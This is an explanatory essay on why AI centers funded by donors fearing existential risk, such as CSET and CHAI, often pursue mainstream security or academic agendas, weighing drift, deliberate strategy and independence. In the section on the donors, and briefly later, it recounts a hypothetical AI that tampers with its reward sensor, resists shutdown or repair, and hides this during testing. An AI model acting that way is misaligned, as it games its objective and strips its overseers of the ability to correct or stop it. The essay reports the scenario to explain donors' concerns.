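# Why AI centers funded out of concern about existential risk often pursue other agendas

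## The donors, the centers and three explanations for the gap

Since the mid-2010s, a few very wealthy donors have funded university centers, think tanks and nonprofits that study artificial intelligence (AI), mainly because they fear that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe or even human extinction. Yet many of these centers write mostly about national security, economic competition, the harms that AI already causes, or ordinary problems in computer science. The centers may have drifted away from their funders' purpose. Donors and centers may have chosen the mainstream topics deliberately, as a better way to serve that purpose. Or the difference may arise because independent researchers choose their own topics.

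The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, is the clearest case. In January 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch it. Open Philanthropy's public grant record, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, lists the focus area as "Potential Risks from Advanced AI." But CSET describes its subject as "the security implications of emerging technologies" in *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead*, a September 2026 job notice for someone to lead a team that studies how governments can use AI effectively. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank on defense policy, received about $5.1 million over three years under the same focus area, according to Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance*.

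### The donors and their fears

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The organization has directed more than $4 billion in grants since 2014, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap*. AI is only one of its causes, which also include global health and farm animal welfare. *Navigating Transformative AI*, the page of Coefficient Giving's AI fund, reports more than 570 grants.

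Transformative AI is Open Philanthropy's term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grant for Open Philanthropy, found that most people who encountered the definition underestimated how large a change it described. To convey the scale, his *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* charts six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. On those measures, the Industrial Revolution was a much larger change than the Black Death or the two world wars.

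Holden Karnofsky set out the reasons for the fear in 2016 in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which made the case for Open Philanthropy to treat AI as a priority. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 percent or more. He expected the effects to be good on balance, but he saw two routes to a global catastrophe. The first was misuse, in which a government, a terrorist group or some other power-seeker could use AI to develop enormously powerful technologies. The second was accident, which he illustrated with reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system to maximize a numerical reward. A system that plays a video game can raise its reward only by playing well. A far more capable system acting in the world could instead tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and then resist anyone who tried to switch it off or repair it. That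 would be a formally correct solution to the problem its programmers had set, and it might never appear in testing, because the system would need wide knowledge of the world to find it.

Karnofsky thought a catastrophic accident was fairly unlikely if people took precautions, but argued that the stakes justified the spending anyway. He said these risks did not apply to the AI systems of the time. He gave lower priority to unemployment and inequality from automation because he expected them to develop gradually and do less extreme damage. Research on present-day harms therefore differs from the work this donor said it was paying for.

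A *catastrophic risk* here is a risk of harm on a global scale. An *existential risk* is, more narrowly, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Usage varies among scholars. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* uses *catastrophe* to mean only extinction or the end of civilization. Open Philanthropy has generally preferred the wider term. Its description of the focus area, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, says the dangers "could plausibly reach the level of global catastrophic risks." The donor's public language was therefore already milder than a reader might expect from its motive.

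Its position has since become more specific. In their 2025 essay *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen, two of the organization's leaders, name three risks: extreme misuse (an engineered pathogen, or a regime that entrenches itself with AI surveillance), loss of human control over AI agents, and military change so fast that a crisis escalates by mistake. They are skeptical of regulation that would not reduce worst-case risks, and they think it "very important" that democracies keep their competitive advantage in AI over authoritarian countries. This complicates the puzzle, because a think tank that writes about competition with China may be working on something its funder has independent reasons to care about.

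Moskovitz has been more direct, telling The New York Times in November 2026 that "A.I. is moving too fast." According to the article, which Jacobine (2026) excerpts in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, he is the biggest funder of nonprofits devoted to AI safety. He was also an early investor in Anthropic, a leading AI company, though he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025.

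Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is the other main individual donor. SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023) records that he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, and Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk* reports that he too invested early in Anthropic. Tallinn reports in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that his giving funded $51 million of grants in 2024. Much of his money moves through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Its organizers write that, if humanity is careless, AI "could entirely replace the human species". Yet the fund's 2026 program also has separate rounds for climate change and animal welfare, open to projects that have nothing to do with AI. A gap between donor and center can also arise because the donor's purposes widen.

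The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns and gives grants. Its first large program distributed $10 million that Elon Musk had donated for research on the risks of advanced AI, as Open Philanthropy noted at the time. Open Philanthropy co-funded the call for proposals.

The number of funders is growing. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) lists the OpenAI Foundation and employees of the leading AI companies among the sources of money. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a projection by Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, that AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both listed their shares. Anthropic listed its shares in November. Only part of such a sum would go to AI research centers, but the new donors, like earlier ones, will face the question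 of what work their money funds.

### The centers

CSET advises American policymakers on AI, computer chips, biotechnology and the technical workforce. It has a large data team and employs translators and China specialists. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016, with Open Philanthropy as a leading funder. Its members study how machines can learn what people want and publish mostly in mainstream computer science journals and conferences.

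The AI governance groups include GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at Oxford), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and the Institute for Law & AI. They study the laws, norms and institutions that could shape how AI affects society, and train people for careers in the field.

Much of the money is *general support*, which a recipient may spend on its whole program rather than on a project the funder specifies. GovAI received $600,000 on those terms in late 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (November 2024)*. CSET's two 2021 grants from Open Philanthropy, of $8 million and $38.9 million, were also general support.

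### Motive, agenda and framing

A donor's *motive* is their reason for giving. A center's *agenda* is what its staff work on, and its *framing* is how they describe that work. The three can differ, and a complaint about one is often really about another.

A center can describe its work differently from its donor and still pursue an agenda close to the donor's interests. CSET's Foundational Research Grants pay for technical research on topics that, in CSET's description, relate to "the potential national security implications of AI over the long term". Open Philanthropy also wanted to fund long-term technical research on AI, in order to prevent accidents. A reader can learn little from the national security wording about whether a given project helps with that. Similarly, a CHAI paper on inferring a person's goals from behavior need not mention catastrophe to be useful, since Karnofsky had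 listed this problem among those where research might reduce accident risk.

Conversely, phrases like "transformative technologies" and "fourth industrial revolution" sound like the donor's vocabulary, but Muehlhauser observed that people who use them typically have a much smaller change in mind. For example, a center that wrote about the transformative effect of AI on office work would use its funder's wording but do almost nothing to address the funder's concern.

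A funder can knowingly support a center whose agenda differs from the funder's own motive. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Muehlhauser explained in 2020 that Open Philanthropy would pay for work on immediate issues if the work had a decent chance of improving the outcome of transformative AI, even if the grantee had no interest in transformative AI. Such work serves an *intermediate goal*, a nearer aim, such as better-advised officials, pursued because achieving it should improve the eventual outcome. His examples of such work included the grants to CSET.

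The trouble with intermediate goals is *sign uncertainty*, or not knowing whether reaching a goal would help or harm in the long run. Tighter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, Muehlhauser wrote, or might give the lead to countries with lower safety standards. Similarly, *export controls* (government limits on selling a technology abroad, here mainly on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China) could slow a reckless competitor or intensify the AI race.

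This doubt can greatly reduce a grant's expected value. In Muehlhauser's example, a $1 million grant has a 60 percent chance of doing nothing and a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If half of the 60 percent is really a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.3 × 100) = 10 units, and each unit costs $100,000. A donor facing this risk has good reason to fund research, training and trusted advisers before paying anyone to campaign for a particular law. This calculation may explain an agenda that looks evasive from outside.

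### Three explanations and what each predicts

*Drift* means that a center's agenda moves away from its funder's purpose without anyone deciding that it should. It happens because universities reward publications in established fields, officials ask for help with current problems, and new managers take over the budget without sharing the concern that led to the funding.

The second explanation is that centers adopt a mainstream agenda or framing as a *deliberate strategy*. On this view, donors and directors expect officials and scientists to listen to recognized experts on recognized subjects, and they expect loud warnings to backfire. Karnofsky worried in 2016 that publicity about AI risk could lead to distorted press coverage and premature regulation, and could turn AI researchers against the whole discussion.

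The third explanation is *healthy independence*. A donor pays good researchers, lets them choose their questions, and accepts that they will sometimes disagree with the donor. Berger and Oehlsen describe Open Philanthropy's early grants this way and call the resulting disagreement "a feature of our approach, not a bug".

These explanations imply different things about evidence that outsiders can check. In the last row, *dissent* can come from people who think the donor's fears are exaggerated or from people who speak about extinction more openly than the donor does.

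| Evidence | Drift | Deliberate strategy | Healthy independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding documents | State a purpose that the later agenda does not serve | Name mainstream topics as intermediate goals from the start | Leave the choice of topics to the center |
| Renewals | Continue from habit, with little mention of the first purpose | Continue while the agenda stays mainstream, for reasons that concern catastrophic risk | Do not depend on what the center concluded |
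| Staff | People who share the donor's concern leave, and conventional specialists replace them | People who share the concern hold senior posts or move into government | Views on AI risk vary widely |
| Findings | Follow what the field, officials or other funders reward | Cluster on questions that matter for transformative AI, whatever the wording | Sometimes contradict the donor |
| Treatment of dissent | Nobody with authority asks what became of the original purpose | Funders favor groups that say little about extinction | Funders go on paying skeptics and alarmists alike |

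Some rows distinguish between the explanations better than others, and renewals are weak evidence. In 2019 Open Philanthropy wrote that it would need to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left. By the time CSET announced its enlarged funding in 2021, Dewey Murdick was the director, and he praised a model in which "the research agenda is shaped by experts". A funder would have renewed if it had checked the new leadership and approved of it, if it trusted the researchers to set their own direction, or if it had stopped paying close attention.

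Helen Toner worked at Open Philanthropy before joining CSET's founding team, and she became CSET's interim executive director in September 2025 (CSET, *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*). Her career fits poorly with simple drift, in which the people closest to the donor's concern leave, but it is compatible with either of the other two explanations.

Findings are probably the best test of these explanations, since a funder can give any reason it likes on a grant page but cannot easily take back an inconvenient result. Berger and Oehlsen point to a study they funded at RAND, a large policy research institute, which found that the language models of the time did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. Another group they funded reached a conclusion that suggested the opposite. Conflicting results like these are what we would expect if the centers were independent,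 but a strategic donor could also have paid for both studies to learn how large the danger was.

More than one of these explanations can be true. One center may follow a strategy while another does what its professors find interesting. A single center can also change from year to year. Its founders may choose a mainstream agenda for reasons related to catastrophic risk, and their successors may keep the agenda after forgetting those reasons. A donor may also intend a center to be independent, believing that officials will trust only researchers who are free to disagree with their funder. The table therefore has to be applied to CSET, CHAI and the governance groups one center and one period at a time.

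## The case that the centers have drifted

Drift can begin with ordinary decisions. A director hires the best-qualified applicant, a researcher answers a question from a congressional office, and a doctoral student writes the paper a good conference will accept. Each decision is reasonable, but many such decisions under the same incentives can replace one agenda with another.

### Goal displacement and institutional similarity

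The sociologist Robert Merton's *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* gives the classic account of *goal displacement*, in which people come to treat a means as an end. Merton argued that a large office needs predictable staff and therefore trains them to follow rules strictly. The staff come to value the rules for their own sake, so that "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". This discipline makes the office efficient in ordinary cases, but it also makes the staff rigidly apply the rules in cases that nobody imagined when the rules were written.

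A think tank has fewer rules than a government department, but its measures of success can displace its goals in the same way. Suppose a center wants officials to trust it so they will listen when transformative AI arrives. Trust is hard to measure, so the managers count briefings and citations. A briefing on military procurement counts as much as one on losing control of an AI system, and it is easier to arrange. Merton's essay is a theoretical argument about bureaucracies, so it explains how displacement could happen at such a center but gives no evidence of how often it does.

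Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organizations in the same field grow alike. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* recounts that Powell used to see colorfully dressed students go into the bathrooms before job interviews and come out in muted business clothes. In their 1983 paper, reprinted as DiMaggio and Powell (2000), *The iron cage revisited*, they distinguished three processes that make organizations more alike. *Coercive* pressure comes from organizations that others depend on, such as a government or a large funder. *Mimetic* change happens when an organization is unsure what to do and copies one that seems successful. *Normative* pressure comes from the professions, whose members share training and carry its standards from one employer to the next.

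According to the paper's hypotheses, organizations should copy one another more, and so grow alike, when their goals are ambiguous and their methods uncertain. This fits the AI centers well, because few goals are harder to check than preventing a catastrophe that has never happened. The staff of a new center in Washington can't tell whether they have lowered the risk, but they can easily see what the established defense think tanks publish.

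The theory explains the role of funding less well. It predicts that an organization that depends on one funder will grow more like that funder. Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET came to more than $100 million by 2021, so CSET should have moved toward Open Philanthropy's concerns. A defender of the drift explanation can reply that general support comes with few instructions, so the daily pressure came from officials and colleagues instead.

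A center that resembles a defense think tank may have become one, or its leaders may have adopted the appearance on purpose. The students in Powell's bathroom anecdote knew exactly what they were doing, and Powell (2023), in slides looking back on the paper, lists "strategic/symbolic conformity" as an effect separate from real homogeneity. Resemblance alone is therefore not enough to show drift, and the case needs more specific evidence about how the agenda changed.

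### How a center could drift

**Recruitment.** A center that wants to advise the US government on AI will look for people who know the government, China or computer chips. In 2019 very few of them had also spent years thinking about transformative AI. A former intelligence analyst who joins a center keeps asking the same questions, consulting the same contacts and judging work by the same standards. If recruitment had changed a center's agenda, its reports would resemble what its staff wrote before they joined, and a topic would disappear when the person who worked on it left. A center that chose its topics first and then hired specialists to cover them would employ much the same people, so it matters which came first.

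Officials have decisions to make this year, so they ask how China's chip industry is doing or whether an agency can buy a certain system. They rarely ask what happens if an AI system resists being switched off. A center that depends on being useful to officials will answer the questions they ask. Its reports should then cluster around new legislation, hearings and budget cycles, and its work on subjects officials don't ask about should shrink. A harder test is whether its staff use their access to raise catastrophic risk. If they brief senior officials for years and never mention it, even when an incident makes the subject timely, then access has probably become the goal.

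At a university, doctorates, jobs and tenure depend on publications, and reviewers can judge a paper that improves on a known method more easily than one about a system nobody has built. This applies more to CHAI than to CSET, since CHAI's members are mostly computer scientists who publish in their field's ordinary venues. If academic rewards were causing drift, the papers the donor paid for would become more like those that comparable researchers wrote without such money. Students would also drop questions that had no natural conference or journal, and would return to them only if the field took an interest.

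A center's agenda may drift when its founding director leaves. A donor may rely on that director's judgment and leave much of the purpose unwritten. The successor takes over the staff, budget and publication schedule, but may not have heard the conversations that explained them. CSET changed directors when Dewey Murdick succeeded Jason Matheny. If its agenda changed soon afterwards, that would support this explanation, especially if references to the original purpose disappeared from plans and job notices at the same time. If the agenda had already been changing for two years, or did not change at all, the departure would explain little.

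New funders may draw a center toward other topics. Centers look for more donors to avoid depending on one, and CSET has added several. The new money may be for a specific project, such as a study of the workforce. Even a modest project grant can have a large effect if the original donor's money is unrestricted, because the director can use that money to cover the rest of the project's budget. If this were happening, the accounts and acknowledgments would show new topics appearing shortly after the grants that named them, with staff time then moving to those topics. This mechanism seems weak for CSET's early years, when one donor supplied most of the budget.

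These mechanisms can reinforce one another. A director hired from the defense world will find it natural to serve defense officials, and a foundation interested in defense will like the resulting reports. The mechanisms also share a weakness as explanations, since each describes a pressure that a determined director could resist.

### What it costs to change a researcher's subject

The best estimate of how much a donor's money could do against such pressures comes from medicine. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) measured how far scientists will change the direction of their work in exchange for funding. It used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which the American Council on Science and Health dates to 2002 through 2009.

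Most NIH applicants propose their own topics. But the agency also issues *requests for applications*, which set aside money for research on a subject it specifies. Scientists can stay with their usual work or move toward the NIH's subject to compete for that money. Myers examined how scientists' decisions to apply varied with the amount of money on offer and how close the subject was to their earlier publications.

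To measure closeness, he used an algorithm that compares the topics in two documents. Myers's online appendix gives the score as

Sim(a, b) = Σⱼ wⱼ,ₐ × wⱼ,ᵦ, where wⱼ,ₓ = λⱼ,ₓ × √(1/fⱼ).

Here λ rises with the number of times topic *j* occurs in a document, and *f* is how common the topic is in the whole literature. A shared topic therefore contributes in proportion to 1/*f*. If two documents both discuss a rare virus, that counts for much more than if both discuss cells.

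Myers also had to account for competition, because a larger pot of money attracts more rivals and so lowers each applicant's chance of winning. A simple comparison could therefore make scientists look less interested in money than they are. His model includes the likely number of rivals when calculating a scientist's expected payoff, which is the expected value of entering minus the cost of entering.

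He found that a scientist would need a fourfold increase in expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to past work. In the abstract of his working paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), he put this at an extra $1 million a year and called the change in direction "a qualitatively small difference". He illustrates a change of that size with a researcher who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. The typical next projects include a dengue vaccine trial in the same species and a DNA vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV.

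Similarity also mattered much more than money in the raw data. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity affected applications about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

The estimate may be too high even for medicine. NIH staff told Myers that they use these requests to fill gaps in their portfolio, which suggests that scientists already found the subjects unattractive. Pressure from Congress, which often asks for research on particular diseases, might bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Myers also found that the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, a benefit that may outweigh the extra cost.

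The result applies only partly to the AI centers. A new center can hire people who already work on the subject it wants, so it doesn't have to persuade existing staff to switch. Part of the cost that Myers describes comes from laboratory equipment, which often costs more than $100,000 apiece, and a policy analyst who moves from missiles to AI needs nothing comparable. A think tank's director can also assign topics, whereas the NIH must wait for applicants.

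Other obstacles to redirecting scientists do apply to new centers. Myers mentions specialized knowledge, habits of thought and personal preferences, which employees bring with them to a new employer. A new center can avoid having to redirect people only if the right people exist, and in 2019 there were very few experts on transformative AI and government. CHAI is a mixed case because its established professors are similar to the scientists in the study, while its doctoral students have little earlier work to abandon and should be much easier to redirect. If Myers is right, a donor who wanted unusual research would do better to pay for new careers than to offer grants to people in the middle of old ones. A donor who hired experienced specialists and gave them general support should expect more work in their specialty.

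### Critics who want more work on extinction

Some donors believe that many AI safety groups have already drifted from reducing existential risk. Michael Dickens, an individual donor who publishes the reasoning behind his gifts, wrote in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) that such groups have a history of seeming likely to prioritize existential risk and then doing unrelated work, or work that predictably increases the risk. He thinks most AI policy organizations begin with an academic question, "what are some novel things we can publish about AI policy?", when they should ask which policies would prevent extinction. His criticism is similar to the argument about academic rewards.

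His review of the previous year had covered 28 charities and placed CSET among five that he would not fund. His first reason was that CSET already had plenty of money, including $105 million from Open Philanthropy by his count. He also looked briefly at its publications and judged most of them tangential or unrelated to existential risk. They were on subjects such as cybersecurity, undesirable output from language models, and ways for the Defense Department to increase its military power with AI. He thought the military work was harmful on balance.

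Dickens had heard that CSET had considerable political influence, but he could see no benefit from it. He contrasted CSET with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that drafted the original version of the California AI safety bill SB 1047. He asked why anyone should expect CSET's private work to be better if its public reports were poor.

Dickens was milder about CHAI. He described its work as mostly technical research, plus some advocacy, which was essentially Stuart Russell using his prominence to argue for regulation. Dickens approved of the advocacy but doubted that Russell needed more money to do it. He put CHAI in a middle group that he would fund if he had a lot more to give. He was judging where additional money would help most and did not claim that CHAI had drifted from its purpose.

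Dickens said he spent only one to two hours on each organization, stopped as soon as he found a reason not to donate, and did not show the organizations his drafts. He warned that he could be "substantially wrong in many cases". In 2025 he reported that his views of most of the groups had not changed, but he did not publish new reviews. An hour or two is enough to see what CSET's reports are about, but not to judge what its staff tell officials in private or whether a report on military AI contains advice that would prevent an accident.

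Dickens's standard also differs from the original donor's, so a center could fail it while doing exactly what Open Philanthropy hoped. Dickens wants a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone proves it safe, and he believes Open Philanthropy has poor judgment on AI policy, partly because it favors respectable groups. Holden Karnofsky, by contrast, worried about premature regulation when he made the case for the AI grants in 2016.

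Dickens's most useful argument for drift is that people inside an institution often hold back their objections until they have more influence, and then never use it. He took the idea from James Thomson's 1968 article on how American officials came to accept the Vietnam War. In Washington, goal displacement can take this form, with a center seeking influence to reduce catastrophic risk and ending up protecting the influence instead. One reader objected that Dickens had collected only the failures, and that slavery ended in the United States partly because its opponents won power within a government that enforced it. Both arguments rely on selected examples, so neither shows how often insiders keep or lose their purpose.

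### The missing starting point

The main objection to this argument is that showing drift requires knowing where a center started. Dickens's review describes CSET's publications around 2024 but does not compare them with what CSET published in 2019. It can therefore show that CSET focused on subjects other than existential risk, but not that its focus had changed. If CSET wrote about China, chips and the technical workforce from its first months, its later reports on those subjects are not evidence of drift.

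A center's original purpose matters as much as its first publications. In 2020, when CSET was almost two years old, Luke Muehlhauser listed the grants to it among those Open Philanthropy had made for the sake of intermediate goals. This counts against the claim that nobody chose the mainstream agenda. Someone who believes the center drifted could answer that the donor chose the agenda as a means to an end and that the center's staff later lost sight of that end. But this narrower claim needs its own evidence, such as an early plan to connect the work on chips or China to transformative AI, and later reports that lack that connection.

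A donor's priorities can also change. In 2025 Open Philanthropy said it wanted democracies to stay ahead in AI, which brought its goals closer to those of a think tank working on US–China competition, even if the think tank had not changed. A fair test of drift must therefore compare a center's later work with the purpose stated in the grant documents and launch announcements when it was first funded.

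## The case that the mainstream framing is deliberate

Muehlhauser described what Open Philanthropy wanted from grants like the one to CSET in his 2020 account of its AI governance grants, which began with an example from the end of the Cold War. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on nuclear proliferation. Ash Carter and other scholars wrote a report for it on the security of the Soviet arsenal, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to present their findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter then helped draft the law that paid for former Soviet states to dismantle their weapons. By 2013 the resulting program had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

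The story is a good guide to what Muehlhauser hoped for, though he used it only to show how much technology governance can achieve and warned against concluding that AI risks resemble loose nuclear weapons. Foundations worried about a catastrophe paid recognized experts, who persuaded two senators, and Congress supplied the money. An important difference from the AI grants is that Carter's report was about the danger that worried the foundations, whereas a report on chip factories or the AI workforce bears on transformative AI only through several further steps.

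### From a distant aim to a grant

Muehlhauser's ultimate goal was a good outcome from transformative AI, especially a lower risk of catastrophe. In a footnote, he traced this goal to *longtermism*, the view that the effects of present choices on the far future matter enormously. He also explained there that he often chose the term "transformative AI" because he hoped readers would find it more concrete than "AI systems of likely longtermist importance".

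No grant can buy such an outcome directly, so a funder must choose intermediate goals. Muehlhauser admitted that Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of them, because it was still changing its mind about what effects they would have. Much of its money therefore went to work that would help it find good goals or would be useful whichever goals it later chose. It paid GovAI and others to study how AI might develop and which goals would help. It funded scholarships and career advice to bring capable people into the field. It also supported training and advice for governments, citing as examples its grants to CSET and the Wilson Center, a foreign policy institute in Washington. It funded advocacy for goals it had already settled on, such as making more people aware of how hard it is to be confident that an advanced AI system will behave as intended.

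On advice to governments, he singled out subjects likely to matter for transformative AI, "such as great power technology competition". CSET is best known for its work on that subject, so its funder was already connecting it to transformative AI in 2020.

Muehlhauser also observed that few people in AI governance shared his concern, which he found understandable because the issues were speculative and lay beyond most people's planning horizon. A funder that supported only people who agreed with it would have had few to fund. The mainstream agenda therefore resulted partly from this shortage, and not only from a theory about how to persuade officials.

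His list of grants shows similar choices repeated over several years, which looks like a policy. Of the 37 grants from 2015 to 2020, he roughly estimates that 22 went almost entirely to AI governance, and at least 12 of those 22 supported work at organizations that specialize in defense or foreign policy. Two of the 12 paid for the work of Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, at the Center for a New American Security in 2017 and 2018, before CSET existed.

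Muehlhauser suspected that some work had helped, including Danzig's writing on how to keep competition over AI from causing a catastrophic accident, data on chip supply chains, and seminars on AI for congressional staff. He presumed that each had improved the odds "by only a very small amount" and offered no way to measure the improvement.

The missing list of goals is a weakness in the strategy. Almost any competent work on AI policy might help someday, so without such a list, neither the funder nor a critic can easily say that a center has failed. Muehlhauser's account is strong evidence that Open Philanthropy chose mainstream topics deliberately, but much weaker evidence that work on them reduces existential risk.

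### What a chance of harm does to a grant

Sign uncertainty explains much of this caution about goals. Muehlhauser's $1 million grant, with its 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit, is worth 40 units if the worst it can do is nothing. He then supposed that it also had a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm. The expected value becomes

(0.4 × 100) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 0) = 20 units.

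The grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but it is worth half as much. If *h* is the chance of harm, the grant is worth 100 × (0.4 − *h*) units. The first two rows below are Muehlhauser's cases, and the other two follow from the formula.

| Chance of 100 units of harm | Expected value | Cost of each expected unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| 20% | 20 units | $50,000 |
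| 30% | 10 units | $100,000 |
| 40% | 0 units | No amount of money buys one |

Open Philanthropy aimed to make only grants whose expected benefit per dollar cleared a threshold. If the threshold were one unit of benefit per $40,000, this grant would pass if it had no chance of causing harm but fail if that chance exceeded 15 percent. A funder can therefore turn down a project it expects to do good. Muehlhauser concluded that Open Philanthropy, which accepted many failures in return for a few very large successes, could tolerate more grants that achieved nothing than grants that backfired.

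He had encountered this problem more often in AI governance than in technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend. The same donor might therefore ask computer scientists to work directly on catastrophic risk and give a think tank a broader assignment.

The calculation is a stronger argument for researching which goals are good than for advising officials. Officials who understand the chip industry better might use that knowledge to slow a dangerous race or to win it. Training people postpones the choice of a goal, but the people a donor trains may still choose badly. Muehlhauser accepted that some doubt usually remained about whether even the work he admired would do more good than harm.

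### Agreement without shared reasons

A donor who pays people with other motives needs some reason to think the partnership can work. Scholars of AI policy were discussing a similar problem at about the same time, the split between people who studied the harms AI already causes, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and people who worried about far more capable future systems. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two camps "presentist" and "futurist" and proposed to reconcile them through their common interest in AI.

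In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the division between the two sets of concerns a mistake. They argued that people who worry about the long term should care about present issues, because the policies and collaborations that form around those issues could significantly affect later outcomes. People who work on present issues could use the long-term camp's forecasts and contingency plans. ÓhÉigeartaigh was executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the time, according to CSER's *Near vs long term AI*. So a leading member of the community that feared catastrophe was using a scientific journal to give that community reasons to take up mainstream topics.

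Stix and Maas (2021) made the fullest version of the argument in *Bridging the Gap*. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of their examples. They argued that such an agreement makes sense when the parties share an urgent practical problem and their underlying disagreement looks intractable, either because nobody can settle it soon or because nobody has time to argue it through.

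Norms for publishing AI research show how this could work. Two researchers may both want developers to think harder before releasing a language model, one because criminals and propagandists could use it and the other because open publication might someday put a far more dangerous system in everyone's hands. They can write a policy together without agreeing on how likely the second danger is. Stix and Maas suggested similar agreements on military AI, disinformation, and technologies that let governments or companies control what people see and think.

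They supported the proposal with episodes from the history of technology. A public quarrel in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, two leading figures in nanotechnology, reduced the field to a caricature and may have weakened its political influence. In the 1950s and 1960s, by contrast, scientists who opposed missile defenses agreed on concrete policies and built ties with officials and Soviet colleagues, which helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. At Asilomar in 1975, biologists set shared standards for experiments that recombined DNA. A few selected cases are not enough to show that unity produces influence. They also don't support hiding a motive, since the missile scientists and the biologists publicly discussed the dangers that worried them.

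Stix and Maas acknowledged that such agreements have limits. Because the parties never work out where their agreement ends, it can collapse when circumstances change. For example, a donor and a defense think tank might both want more reliable military AI, then fall out when the armed forces deploy it faster because it is more reliable. An early agreement can also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. And people may settle on a phrase such as "responsible AI", which commits nobody to anything. Stix and Maas called this the worst of both worlds, because it suppresses the disagreement without producing a policy.

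Their model also does not fully fit the relationship between a donor and a center. They had in mind two groups of scholars who could each walk away, but a center that depends on a donor has a reason to keep quiet about its disagreements with that donor. The idea did not unite the field either. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, found the two communities still at odds and urged them to evaluate particular risks separately from the politics of risk.

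### An open version and a concealed one

This kind of cooperation can be open or concealed. It is open when the donor publishes its motive and the center works on a problem that both think is worth solving. An analyst who studies chip supply chains out of concern about China hides nothing by not mentioning extinction, because it was never the reason for the work. Cooperation is concealed when people who believe that AI could kill everyone leave that belief out, or substitute a milder one, because they expect listeners to dismiss them otherwise.

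Both versions can produce the same report. They differ in what the writer believes and what readers will wrongly infer about that belief, so nobody can tell them apart by counting how often a center mentions extinction. Statements that donors and staff make elsewhere, especially in answer to direct questions, are better evidence.

A motive can also be public without being widely known. An official at a briefing on computer chips has probably not read the footnotes on a funder's website, which helps explain why press reports could later present the network of funders and policy staff as a discovery. A center could solve most of this problem by telling officials who pays for its work and why.

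### The honesty objection

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who share the donors' fear, made the harshest attack on the concealed version. They ran Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), they described reasoning they had heard too often from colleagues, business contacts and politicians. According to this reasoning, it would be wonderful to stop progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, but that is infeasible, so one should argue for something feasible instead. Anyone who admits to the more extreme view will lose credibility on the feasible proposal, so one should be tactical about what one says while avoiding outright falsehoods.

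Leahy and Alfour called this lying. They thought people lie when they hide their beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things", whatever their intentions. They also thought it was bad strategy. People had often told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed with stopping all AGI progress immediately, and they blamed this on colleagues who privately thought it should stop but would not say so in public. "Whenever you lie, you shoot potential allies at random in the back," they wrote. They wanted Open Philanthropy to say publicly that in a sane world all AGI progress would stop, and that if it did not, there was more than a 10 percent chance that everyone would die. They admitted that candor would hurt people in the short term, and some critics of the funders later saw the closure of the Center for AI Policy as an example of that harm.

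They were directly criticizing support for *responsible scaling policies*, in which AI companies promise to adopt certain safety measures before they build more capable systems. But the objection applies equally to a think tank whose staff brief officials about Chinese chips and keep quiet about their fear of extinction.

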